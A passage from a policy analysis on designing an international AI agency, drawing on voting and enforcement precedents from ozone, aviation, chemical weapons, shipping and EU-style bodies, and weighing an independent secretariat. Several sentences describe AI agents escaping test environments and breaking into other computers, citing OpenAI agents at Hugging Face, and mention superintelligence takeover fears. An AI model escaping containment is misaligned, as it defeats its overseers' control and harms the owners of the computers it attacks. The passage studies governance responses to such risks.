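Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to an AI agency in one respect, since the United States was far ahead in the technology. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted the goodwill that an international organisation would bring. Under the early rules, an important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from others, so it required at least some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without any Europeans, so its partners could do little more than delay a decision. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik.

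### Majority votes between states

Early international organisations required unanimity because sovereign states did not want to be outvoted, but the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found unanimity impractical and began to use majority votes. In the decades after the Second World War, according to Forethought, about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. But many of those votes produced only recommendations, and organisations that dealt with security, as an AI agency partly would, were more likely to require unanimity. A better test of whether states would accept majority voting in an AI agency is whether they have accepted majority votes that bind them on something important.

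The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every UN member belongs to it, including the United States and China. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other members. The adjustment then binds every member, including any that voted against it, about six months after notification, without ratification.

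In 1987, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the rich countries that used most of them. Governments agreed to replace this rule with the double majority in 1990, when they were trying to bring in China and India, and both joined within two years. The double majority gave neither group of countries control over the other, and no single country a veto. Weighting votes by AI computing power would bring back the problem with the 1987 rule by favouring the countries that have the most of it.

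Members have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, without needing a vote. The voting rule can still encourage agreement, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out. The same seems to be true in the EU's committees, where most opinions are unanimous although a qualified majority would be enough.

The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, needs a two-thirds vote to adopt standards on matters such as pilot licences and aircraft noise. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. A state that cannot or does not want to comply can file a "difference", a notice to other governments and airlines of how its rules depart from the standard, and the United States has filed many.

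Other states may refuse the airlines of a government that files a difference and departs too far from the standards. They are obliged to recognise a country's aircraft and pilot certificates only if its requirements meet the minimum standards. States cannot file differences to the rules for flying over the high seas, where aircraft from many countries share airspace that no country controls, so the council's vote on those rules binds every state.

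**Chemical weapons.** Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on that state's territory at short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members according to Wasil and colleagues, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority of its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

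Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes in the Executive Council, so 11 members can let it go ahead just by abstaining. If the Council instead had to approve each inspection by its usual two-thirds majority for important decisions, 14 members could prevent one. Requiring a majority to stop an inspection, rather than to approve it, makes it nearly impossible for a great power to protect itself or an ally by collecting votes.

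No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly, risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and might be accused in return. Governments have preferred less confrontational methods, such as the OPCW's fact-finding missions in Syria. The rule may have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to tell. An AI agency with the same rule might have the same problem, with states reluctant to request inspections, unless its staff or scientists could also request them.

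The convention also lets the inspected state remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would need to see the computers, so the terms on which states accepted near-automatic inspections in 1993 would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has more experience of binding majority votes than almost any other global body. According to the IMO, amendments to its early treaties usually took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted them, which caused long delays. In the 1970s it moved to "tacit acceptance". Under this procedure, once members adopt an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, it takes effect unless a third of the parties, or states with half of the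 world's merchant fleet, object (Bloomberg, 2025).

The fleet test weights each country's vote by the ships registered there, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have far more weight than most countries whose companies own the ships. An agency that weighted votes by the location of data centres could likewise give host countries more weight than the countries whose companies own the data centres.

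In April 2025, 63 states supported the Net-Zero Framework, which combines a fuel standard for ships with a charge on their emissions. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net Zero Framework* noted that formal adoption in October would require a two-thirds majority. The United States tried to prevent adoption. In August, four members of the American cabinet called the framework "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, the State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for it, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. Bloomberg lists port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs among the threats. The United States also proposed dropping tacit acceptance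 for the framework, so that each country would have had to opt in after the vote.

The framework never came to a vote. On 17 October members decided by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. Saudi Arabia proposed this, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), whereas The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) attributes the suggestion to the IMO's own staff. China had openly supported the framework, but it voted for the delay, as did India. Greece and Cyprus abstained although the EU was in favour, CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* reports. (CIMAC is an association of engine makers and users.)

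Supporters needed two thirds of the vote to adopt the framework, but opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone it, and they got 54% of the votes cast. An AI agency would have the same weakness if opponents without enough votes to reject a standard could still adjourn the meeting.

A year later the framework was no closer to adoption. In spring 2026 the IMO agreed to examine alternatives without the charge. A State Department press statement, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026), presented this as an American victory. Members had reserved 4 December for the postponed vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on 30 November the IMO gave that day to its regular committee instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most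 members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the framework but accepted a weaker outline as the basis for talks in April 2027. The outline leaves the emissions targets undecided and might let shipping companies make profitable investments instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that deciding at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His argument has merit, because governments that lose a vote still have to inspect the ships in their own ports. But this reluctance to force a vote also lets a determined minority win concessions under majority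 voting much like those it would get with a veto.

The framework may never have had two-thirds support, in which case the voting rule worked as intended. In October 2025, The Maritime Executive called defeat a strong possibility. Even so, the American threats probably changed some votes, and they show how a great power might respond to majority voting on AI. It only needs to sway enough countries to deny the other side its majority, and it can start with those that depend on it most. The United States could threaten to cut off a small member of an AI agency from advanced chips or American models, and few governments would take that risk over a technical standard.

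### What the successful rules have in common

The votes on ozone and aviation cover narrow technical subjects. An ozone adjustment can change the limits for a chemical the treaty already covers, but adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which each state can decline to ratify. Forethought adds that experts staffed the early technical unions and accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. The shipping framework went further because it would have raised and spent money. According to BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, several governments doubted that MARPOL allowed such a measure, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties agreed. In AI, a vote on how to test a model for hacking ability would resemble the ozone and aviation votes, while a vote to suspend training at a particular company would be much more like the shipping vote, with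 more money at stake.

States also consented to these voting rules when they joined, before they knew which votes they would lose. Such consent is easier to ask for at the start, when nobody can be sure which country will be furthest ahead in ten years. However, as Medellín's case showed, consent in a treaty may not be enough in American law. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce a different kind of Montreal Protocol decision, one on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, as law. It saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make law for the United States. Congress had dealt with adjustments separately, by including them in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol.

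Finally, states can leave the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice, and they can opt out of most aviation standards by filing a difference. For AI, such exits would be harmless in some areas and dangerous in others. If Kazakhstan used its own form for reporting incidents, the agency's staff would have some extra work. If the United States or China exempted its laboratories from a standard for keeping AI agents inside their test environments, the agents could break into computers in any country, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The closest precedent is aviation's rule that states cannot file differences for flights over the high seas. Other members would have good reason to demand the same rule for containment standards, but that would give a great power that wanted to keep its freedom a good reason not to join.

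## EU-style institutions outside the EU

Norway applies most of the EU's market law, although its voters rejected membership of the EU's forerunner in 1972 and of the EU in 1994. Other countries have adopted different parts of the EU's design. Four Andean countries share a court modelled on the EU's, Russia and four of its neighbours have their own commission and court, and nine countries in eastern and south-eastern Europe let a secretariat bring cases against them under EU energy law.

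### Two pillars in the European Economic Area

The European Economic Area (EEA), in force since 1994, extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. All three belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a small group of states outside the EU. They accept EU rules on goods, services, capital and workers, but stay out of the customs union and the common policies on farming and fisheries.

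Negotiators first planned a joint court with judges from both sides. The Court of Justice objected in 1991 because judges outside the EU's system could have ended up deciding what EU law meant. The two sides settled on two "pillars" instead. In one, the Commission and the Court of Justice remain responsible for the EU. In the other, the EFTA Surveillance Authority does the Commission's work, and the EFTA Court reviews the Authority's decisions and hears the cases it brings against the governments of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under the competition rules, for example, the Commission supervises the EU states and the Authority supervises the other three, according to Liechtenstein's national administration (Liechtensteinische Landesverwaltung, 2025).

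The Authority can impose large fines on companies. In 2020 it fined Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, about 112 million euros for abusing its market position. The EFTA Court upheld the fine two years later.

The EFTA Court has less power than the Court of Justice, though. It cannot fine a government that ignores its rulings. National judges may ask it what EEA law means, but they do not have to, and its answers are advisory. For years, Norwegian courts convicted people of fraud for drawing benefits while in other EEA countries, although EEA rules protected many of them. Dozens went to prison before the government admitted the mistake in 2019. The EFTA Court could have corrected it much earlier if a judge in one of these cases had asked for its opinion.

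A new EU law applies in the three countries only after the EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three states decide by consensus, adds it to the agreement. A country's parliament must also consent if the law requires changes to national legislation. Norway and Iceland then need a national measure to bring the law into force, even if it is a regulation.

The system nevertheless handles a great deal of law. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) took more than 300 decisions in 2024, on subjects from bank capital to environmental reporting. On average, the three states had failed to put 1.3% of directives into national law on time, up from 1.1%. In January 2026 the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Binnenmarktanzeiger* (2026) reported a slight rise in Liechtenstein's overdue directives and open infringement cases, but Liechtenstein's record was still very good compared with the other 29 EEA states.

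The three states have kept their formal sovereignty, and any of their governments can veto a new law. But the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement, and they could lose access to the market. Norway's government announced in 2011 that it would refuse an EU directive on postal services, and a new government dropped the refusal two years later.

### The AI Act's slow route to Norway

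The AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement on 12 November 2026, according to a Norwegian ministry note in *KI-forordningen* (2026) on Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation. In *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the Norwegian Government had aimed to have a national AI law in force from late summer 2026. In August, then digital minister Karianne Tung hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending partly on talks with the EU (Estep, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, 2026). The Norwegian law firm BAHR considers entry into force before mid-2027 rather unlikely in its guide *The EU AI Act*.

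Meanwhile, the EU has changed the law that Norway is trying to adopt. Norway opened a consultation on the Digital Omnibus amendments on 30 October, three months after they took effect in the EU. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) points out that Norway had no vote on them.

The three countries have observer seats on the AI Board. Under its rules (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024), they can join discussions but not vote, and the chair can exclude them from particular items if members ask. The European Commission lists ten Board meetings up to 18 November 2026, so these countries have had two years to comment on how the EU applies a law that does not yet bind them.

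General-purpose models pose the hardest legal problem. A ministry note from December 2024, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, concluded that the Commission's exclusive power over these models would need special wording in the Joint Committee's decision, and that the Norwegian parliament would have to consent. Norway's constitution lets parliament transfer powers over people and companies to an international organisation by a three-quarters majority, but only if Norway is a member, and Norway is not a member of the EU. Parliament can otherwise transfer only powers that it considers minor, and the power to demand a model's weights or fine a company 3% of its turnover is hard to describe as minor.

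Financial regulation offers a way around this problem. In one financial act, a text from the Council of the EU inserts "the EFTA Surveillance Authority" after the name of the EU's securities regulator, and gives companies in the three states a right of review in the EFTA Court. The EU regulator usually drafts the decision and the Authority adopts it. The European Commission proposed much the same arrangement for crypto-assets. A February 2025 text, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris (2025), also covers disagreements between the European Central Bank and the Authority. They must try to reach a common position, and if they fail, either can ask for the dispute to go to the Joint Committee.

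If the parties copied this for AI, the AI Office would test a Norwegian company's model and draft a decision, the Authority would adopt it, and the company could challenge it in the EFTA Court. But the parties have not settled the matter, and the ministry was still assessing the necessary adaptations in November 2026. Nkom, Norway's communications authority, expects national supervisors to deal with general-purpose models only indirectly, for instance when a company builds ChatGPT into a high-risk system. Nav, the welfare agency, told the government it was unclear how supervision and penalties would affect models developed in Norway.

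The answer matters little for now, because the ministry knows of few or no Norwegian providers of such models. BAHR also notes that the AI Act already covers Norwegian companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Those companies came under the Act through the EU market before the EEA's institutions could extend it to Norway.

### The Andean court and its trademark cases

Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru founded what is now the Andean Community in 1969. Chile has since withdrawn, and Venezuela joined and later left, so four members remain. The Community's decisions generally apply in member countries without national legislation. Its tribunal, which opened in 1984, is a deliberate copy of the EU's Court of Justice. It answers questions from national judges and hears cases against governments, and it adopted the EU doctrines of direct effect and primacy.

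By 2009 the Andean Tribunal of Justice had issued more than 1,400 rulings, which made it the third most active international court in the world, according to Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*. More than 90% of its cases concerned intellectual property. Governments and companies generally followed Andean law in that field. In others, such as tariffs, customs and taxes, the rules were full of exceptions and governments often got around them.

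A typical case might start when a national agency refuses to register a company's trademark. The company sues the agency, and the national judge asks the Andean Tribunal of Justice how to interpret the Andean rule. The agency can also use the tribunal's answer for later applications. Over time, its officials and the lawyers who regularly deal with them come to rely on the tribunal.

These officials also made it easier for the tribunal to stand up to governments. Alter and Helfer's later book chapter, also called *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, describes how their relationship with the agencies helped the judges resist pressure from the United States and multinational drug companies. In 2001, for example, the tribunal ruled that Peru had broken Andean law by granting Pfizer a patent on a new use for the active ingredient in Viagra.

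Helfer and colleagues give three reasons why this success did not spread:

- Rules in other fields were vaguer and had more loopholes, partly because the members' most important trading partners were outside the Community.
- The judges interpreted the law narrowly, without trying to promote a common market as the EU's judges had done, so companies had less reason to sue.
- Other fields lacked groups whose professional interests depended on enforcing Andean law. The study considers this perhaps the most important reason.

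The study coded the tribunal's published answers to national judges up to 2007 and drew on interviews with more than forty people, including officials, judges and lawyers, some of whom had a professional stake in the tribunal's success. It does not cover later years. Its central comparison is still unusually good, because the same judges, with the same powers over the same weak states, succeeded in one field and mostly failed in the others. The design of the court therefore cannot explain the difference.

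### The Eurasian Economic Union

Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan founded the Eurasian Economic Union with a treaty signed in 2014, and Armenia and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2015. The Union has a common customs tariff and a commission in Moscow whose decisions apply directly in all five countries. Russia has more than three quarters of the Union's people and over 80% of its economy, while Germany, the EU's largest member, has less than a fifth of the EU's people and about a quarter of its economy.

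The commission has a board of full-time officials, with equal numbers from each country, and above it a council of deputy prime ministers. The board takes many of its decisions by a two-thirds majority, as a supranational body might, but a government that objects to a decision has 15 days after publication to ask for it to be changed or cancelled. The deputy prime ministers consider the request first. If the government is still unhappy, its prime minister can take the matter to the other prime ministers and finally to the presidents. All three groups decide by consensus, and the board's decision does not take effect while they consider it.

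In the Eurasian Economic Union, a dispute over a customs code can reach five presidents, whereas no EU government can take an AI Act case away from the Commission. The Eurasian consensus rule serves Russia's smaller partners as well as Russia. Kazakhstan and Belarus wanted protection from being outvoted or pushed around, and the rule gives each of them the same veto as Russia.

The Union's court, in Minsk, has two judges from each country. Companies can challenge the commission's decisions there, and governments can sue each other. An earlier court could answer questions from senior national courts and hear cases that the commission of the time brought against governments, but the 2014 treaty dropped both powers. The treaty also bars the judges from overriding national or Union law. If they find that a commission decision breaks the treaty, it stays in force until the commission corrects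 it, normally within 60 days. If a government ignores a judgment, another government can complain to the presidents, whose decisions again need the losing government's agreement.

In the first case between two members of the Union, decided in 2017, Russia won against Belarus, whose customs officers had seized goods travelling between Kaliningrad and the rest of Russia. No member sued Russia when it restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan in 2016, not even Kazakhstan, whose trade the restrictions disrupted. Ukraine, which is not a member, took Russia to the WTO and lost because the panel accepted Russia's security defence.

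The Eurasian Economic Union still does a lot of routine work on tariffs and product rules. It has done much less to restrain Russia, its strongest member, and no redesign of its court would enable Kazakhstan to force Russia to comply.

### The Energy Community

The Energy Community Treaty, in force since 2006, requires Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Ukraine to adopt EU rules in areas including electricity, gas, renewable energy and pollution from power stations. The EU is also a party and pays nearly all of the Energy Community's budget. Ministers agree on which new EU laws to add.

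Its secretariat in Vienna can open a case against a government on its own initiative or after a complaint, including one from a company. The first steps closely follow the Commission's procedure against EU member states, from the opening letter to the formal opinion. If these steps don't resolve the case, an advisory committee of lawyers gives its view, and the secretariat then takes the case to a council with one minister from each member country and two EU representatives.

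For most of the energy rules, a simple majority of the ministers can find a breach. Suspending a country's rights is harder, because the ministers must agree that the breach is serious and persistent. They cannot impose fines, and the secretariat has no court to turn to instead.

Bosnia shows how weak this can be. In 2013 the ministers found that Bosnia had not adopted the gas legislation it had promised, which the leaders of Republika Srpska, one of its two regions, opposed. In 2015 they suspended some of Bosnia's voting rights and stopped reimbursing its officials' travel expenses, but years later it still had no such law. Several Balkan countries have also let coal-fired power stations emit far more sulphur dioxide than the rules allow, because cleaning them up would be expensive and closing them would threaten jobs and electricity supplies.

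Ukraine did more, separating its gas pipeline operator from Naftogaz, the state gas company, at the start of 2020, as EU rules required. The secretariat in Vienna helped, but Ukraine had strong reasons to reform its gas sector regardless, because it wanted closer ties with the EU and needed a new contract for carrying Russian gas to European customers.

### Why some copies worked better than others

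| | What it copied | What it left out or weakened | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Market law, a regulator and a court | Votes on new laws, their automatic effect, and fines for governments | Good in most fields, with delays |
| Andean Community | Directly applicable law and a court that advises national judges | A large internal market and strong penalties | Good in intellectual property, poor in most other fields |
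| Eurasian Economic Union | A commission with binding decisions and a court | Questions from national judges, the commission's power to sue governments, and finality of its decisions | Routine trade rules, but little restraint on Russia |
| Energy Community | Energy law and a secretariat that opens cases | A court and fines | Some major reforms, but weak compliance with costly rules |

The EEA has the best record. Access to the EU market may explain this, but Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are also rich countries with capable officials and independent courts, and might have kept most of their promises under a weaker system. The Energy Community offers a partial check. Its members also want EU market access, and several hope to join the EU, but they have generally had weaker administrations and a poorer record. Market access seems to help most where a government can also keep its promises.

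The Andean Community has four members and the Eurasian Union five, but neither has enforced its rules consistently, so a small membership does not guarantee consistent enforcement. Copying the EU's institutions does not guarantee it either, as the Andean tribunal's failures outside intellectual property show. The design of the institutions does matter when someone wants to use them. Andean trademark owners could reach the tribunal through an ordinary lawsuit in their own country, while the Eurasian treaty ruled out this route.

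An AI agency would need similar users. National AI regulators and testing institutes are the best candidates, especially if they relied on the agency's test methods in their daily work. Companies might also want a common interpretation of the rules to avoid repeating the same test in ten countries. It is harder to see who would regularly sue over a rule on keeping AI agents inside their test environments. A trademark owner gains from winning a case, whereas the benefits of preventing an escape are spread over everyone whose computers the agents might have attacked.

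The four cases are much less informative about the United States and China. They concern trade and energy, where a breach usually costs money, and none of them required a government to open its most secret laboratories to a rival. In the EEA and the Energy Community, smaller countries adopt rules that the EU wrote for itself and that its own institutions enforce within the EU. No member of the Andean Community has comparable power over the others. Russia does in the Eurasian Union, and the union's court has not restrained it. The evidence is most useful for the twenty countries behind the September appeal and any others that might adopt a larger partner's AI rules in exchange for access to its chips, models or market.

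A two-pillar system might still appeal to rival powers, since American and Chinese supervisors could apply the same rules without either having authority over the other's companies. In the EEA, however, the two pillars seldom diverge far, because the EU writes the rules and the EFTA states have much more to lose than the EU if the arrangement breaks down. In a joint committee that decides by consensus, the United States and China would not face the same pressure to agree, and each supervisor could keep applying its own interpretation of the rules.

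## The case for and against a Commission-like secretariat

If an American and a Chinese supervisor shared one rulebook, they could interpret it differently for years. The EU avoids this for general-purpose models by leaving decisions to the Commission, whose officials take orders from no government. An international AI agency could do the same by letting its secretariat decide and having member states advise it. Rival powers would probably find this harder to accept than any other part of the EU's system.

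### Officials decide and governments advise

Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union, reproduced in *Title III Provisions on the Institutions*, makes the Commission "completely independent" and forbids its members to seek or take instructions from any government. Article 245 of the EU's other main treaty, reproduced on the UK's official legislation website, requires governments to respect that independence and not try to influence commissioners in their work. CVCE's *Independence of Members* traces the rule to the Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s.

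Governments still choose the commissioners. National leaders propose a president by qualified majority, and the European Parliament elects that person. The other members are chosen from governments' suggestions. Parliament must approve the whole Commission and can later force it to resign. But a government cannot dismiss the commissioner it suggested or dictate that commissioner's vote on a case.

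The European Artificial Intelligence Board has much less power than its membership suggests. Under its rules of procedure, adopted in 2024, each state has one vote regardless of size. The Board tries to agree its opinions by consensus, but if a member asks for a formal vote, a simple majority of 14 states is enough. In a written vote, a state that misses the deadline counts as agreeing. The AI Office has no vote, but it convenes the meetings, prepares the agenda, drafts the minutes and chairs the sub-groups that do the detailed work.

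Suppose the AI Office plans to evaluate a model from Mistral and the French government objects. The Office must first consult the Board. If France wants a separate discussion, it can suggest an agenda item, which the Office and the chair must consider. If two other states support a reasoned request, the Office "should" add the item. An opinion against the evaluation then needs 14 votes. Even if all 27 states voted for it, the Commission could legally go ahead with the evaluation.

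In practice it would hesitate, because the same governments help to set its budget and choose its successors. A simple majority of them can also make the AI Office call a Board meeting, and the Board can change the agenda at the start of any meeting and issue opinions that nobody requested.

International organisations commonly bar their staff from taking outside instructions. Article VII of the IAEA's statute (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) applies this rule to the director general and staff, but it also has the staff serve under regulations made by the Board of Governors, which consists of states. *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr, 2024) calls that board the agency's most important policy body. Inspectors report what they find, and the governors decide whether a state has broken its obligations.

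Staff usually prepare decisions and a council of states makes them. A treaty that copied only the wording of Article 17(3) would therefore create another agency like the IAEA. To get something like the Commission, states would also have to give the staff the power to decide.

### Why governments give decisions away

Political scientists suggest that a government may hand power to officials it does not control because politicians lack expertise, want to save time or hope to avoid blame. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, finds some merit in these explanations but thinks the more important reason today is that governments need others to believe their promises.

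Majone gives the example of several countries that agree to impose heavy fines on polluting factories but leave each national regulator to collect them. Each regulator would be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and the other countries would struggle to prove it, because enforcement always involves some judgement about which cases to bring. If the Commission supervises enforcement, each country's promise to fine polluters becomes easier to believe.

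AI safety involves even more judgement. If a Chinese regulator approved a laboratory's precautions against AI agents escaping, American officials could not easily tell whether the regulator was being lenient or really believed the precautions were adequate. Chinese officials would have the same doubt about an American approval.

Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, reached a related conclusion about the EU. *The Choice for Europe* (1998), as quoted by Jupille and Parsons (2022), attributes European integration to commercial advantage, the bargaining power of important governments and the wish to make commitments between states credible. In *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (2018), Moravcsik distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Some only need coordination, because nobody gains by departing from them. A common form for reporting AI incidents would be an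 example. In others, each government has a reason to cheat, so states are more willing to delegate decisions or accept majority votes. That is why the EU's strongest institutions sometimes deal with its most sensitive subjects, such as farming and money.

On this theory, a limit on dangerous AI development is a good candidate for delegation because it is so sensitive. But Moravcsik now thinks his earlier work exaggerated how often states need supranational officials. EU governments have increasingly preferred informal understandings and joint decisions. He also argues that even the European Central Bank, which is formally very independent, cannot make major policy changes without the approval of the more powerful member states.

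Officials may also develop aims that differ from those of the governments that appointed them. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, describes how governments try to prevent this. They can write detailed procedures in advance, listen to complaints, allow judges to review decisions, and use their control over budgets and appointments. But governments have to agree before they can punish officials, so officials are fairly safe while governments disagree. Pollack calls changing the Commission's powers in the treaties the "nuclear option" because it requires unanimity.

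The rule for dismissing the head of an AI agency would therefore matter as much as any promise of independence. If dismissal needed the consent of both the United States and China, a head whom the United States wanted to remove could stay in office with China's support, and would have a strong reason to keep that support. If either country could dismiss the head alone, the head would have to please both. The Commission deals with 27 governments, none of which can protect or remove it alone.

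Governments seem to be most careful when they delegate powers to make their commitments more credible. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of EU legislation and found, to his surprise, that legal limits on the Commission's powers were generally more associated with this kind of delegation than with delegation for efficiency. This may be because a government that gives away a decision it might later want back has good reason to set limits first. Rival states in an AI agency would probably want tighter limits than the EU's members did.

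### What rivals could gain from one

A secretariat with standing authority could act faster than a council of ambassadors. AI agents that have escaped from a test can break into other computers within hours, and secretariat staff could ask the laboratory for its logs the same day. Ambassadors would have to wait for instructions from their capitals, and some would be told to delay.

The need for expertise is not a strong argument for a secretariat. Majone points out that governments can hire specialists when they want them, and several already have AI testing institutes. But the United States and China will not believe each other's experts.

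The best argument for a Commission-like secretariat is that its staff could publish findings without member governments' approval. Suppose evaluators discover that a Chinese company failed to report a serious incident. If a council had to approve their report by consensus, China could insist on removing that finding. China could still reject a finding that the staff published on their own authority, but it could not keep other governments from reading it. This independence would also help companies that had done nothing wrong, because the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a report clearing an American company if the US government could have edited it.

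A secretariat might also arouse less suspicion than inspection by a rival. An American laboratory would presumably rather admit a Swiss or Kenyan engineer who works for the agency than a Chinese official. But the government asking for the inspection would rather send its own people, because it trusts them most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) favours that government's preference. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) would kill everyone. The treaty would have American and Chinese inspectors work side by side. Neutral staff may be easier for both sides to accept because they are neither side's first choice.

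### Five premises

A secretariat that makes decisions about rival powers can work only if most of the following are true:

1. Members gain more from a rule that everyone keeps than from breaking it.
2. Members can correct the staff's mistakes before they do lasting damage.
3. No government or company captures the staff, meaning that the staff come to serve its interests.
4. Inspected laboratories' secrets stay safe.
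5. A member that loses a decision stays in the agency.

The EU can take most of these for granted when it regulates AI models, but each would be in doubt in an international agency with the United States and China as members.

#### The rewards of cheating

A simple calculation shows what inspectors would have to achieve. Suppose a limit on AI training is worth 3 points to each power if both respect it, and each gets 1 point if both ignore it. A power that secretly breaks the limit while the other respects it gets 5. If the other finds out, it abandons the limit too, and both get 1.

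If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p* points on average, or 5 − 4*p*. That is less than 3 only if *p* is above 50%. If a secret lead is worth 21 points instead of 5, the average falls below 3 only if *p* is above 90%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why whether the first premise holds depends on the rule being enforced. A laboratory that breaks a rule about keeping AI agents inside their test environments saves some time and money, and its own country may suffer if the agents escape, so reasonably good inspections could be enough to deter it. A government that breaks a limit on training might hope for a decisive military advantage, and no secretariat could promise to catch it nine times out of ten.

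The United States and China would also judge the same limit differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China might see the same motive the Soviet Union saw in any rule that let American companies keep models that Chinese companies could no longer match. A limit low enough for both countries to reach would give up the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their proposal.

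They have a strong reply, which is that cheating brings no reward if superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. But this deters cheating only if governments believe it. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and the US government's continued opposition to global governance of AI does not suggest that it has changed its mind much.

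#### Mistakes that no court can undo

If the Commission wrongly fines a company, judges can cancel the fine and the company gets its money back. If an international secretariat wrongly orders a Chinese laboratory to stop training a model for three months, a tribunal can cancel the order, but the laboratory will still have lost three months while an American competitor kept working.

Governments put up with such mistakes from their own regulators, and do not suspect a rival country of arranging them. In an international agency whose members include rivals such as the United States and China, even an honest error would look like a favour to the other side.

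It would help if an order to stop expired after a few weeks unless another body, such as a tribunal or a council, confirmed it. A laboratory might still lose those weeks, but that would be easier to bear than losing a year in litigation.

Staff could also make the opposite mistake and clear a dangerous model, and other governments might then relax their own precautions. The best protection is for national institutes to keep testing models themselves, so that nobody relies entirely on the agency. This would cost more, but it would also give the staff a check on their work.

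The second premise is therefore fairly safe for findings, which the staff can correct in public, but much less so for orders that stop a laboratory's work.

#### Capture

The Commission is a doubtful example of a politically independent body. Majone (2000) argued that it was becoming more politicised and closer to Parliament, which threatened the credibility that had justified giving it power. He proposed delegating more to independent agencies. For AI models, the EU instead kept the decisions in the Commission. The commissioners who would decide whether to fine OpenAI also have to negotiate with the American government over trade.

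An AI agency would be easier to capture because few people can do the work. An engineer good enough to inspect OpenAI has quite possibly worked there or for a competitor, and may want to go back at several times the agency's salary. The agency could require a waiting period before staff join a company they have inspected, but a long one would make hiring even harder.

Governments could pressure their own citizens on the secretariat's staff. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American laboratories would object to Chinese staff, however honest the individuals were. China could answer that American intelligence reportedly used UN inspectors to spy on Iraq in the 1990s. Excluding both nationalities would remove these objections, but it would also exclude a large part of the world's AI talent.

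A single, fairly long term for the agency's head would remove one source of pressure, since the head would not need anyone's support for a second term. The head could also assign inspectors at random to mixed teams, making it harder for a government to place a friendly one on a particular case. Neither measure would stop a great power from threatening the whole agency. If Moravcsik is right about the European Central Bank, formal independence gives way when the most powerful members care enough.

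This premise is more plausible for routine tests than for a crisis. Unfortunately, governments would want independent staff most of all in a crisis.

#### Secrets

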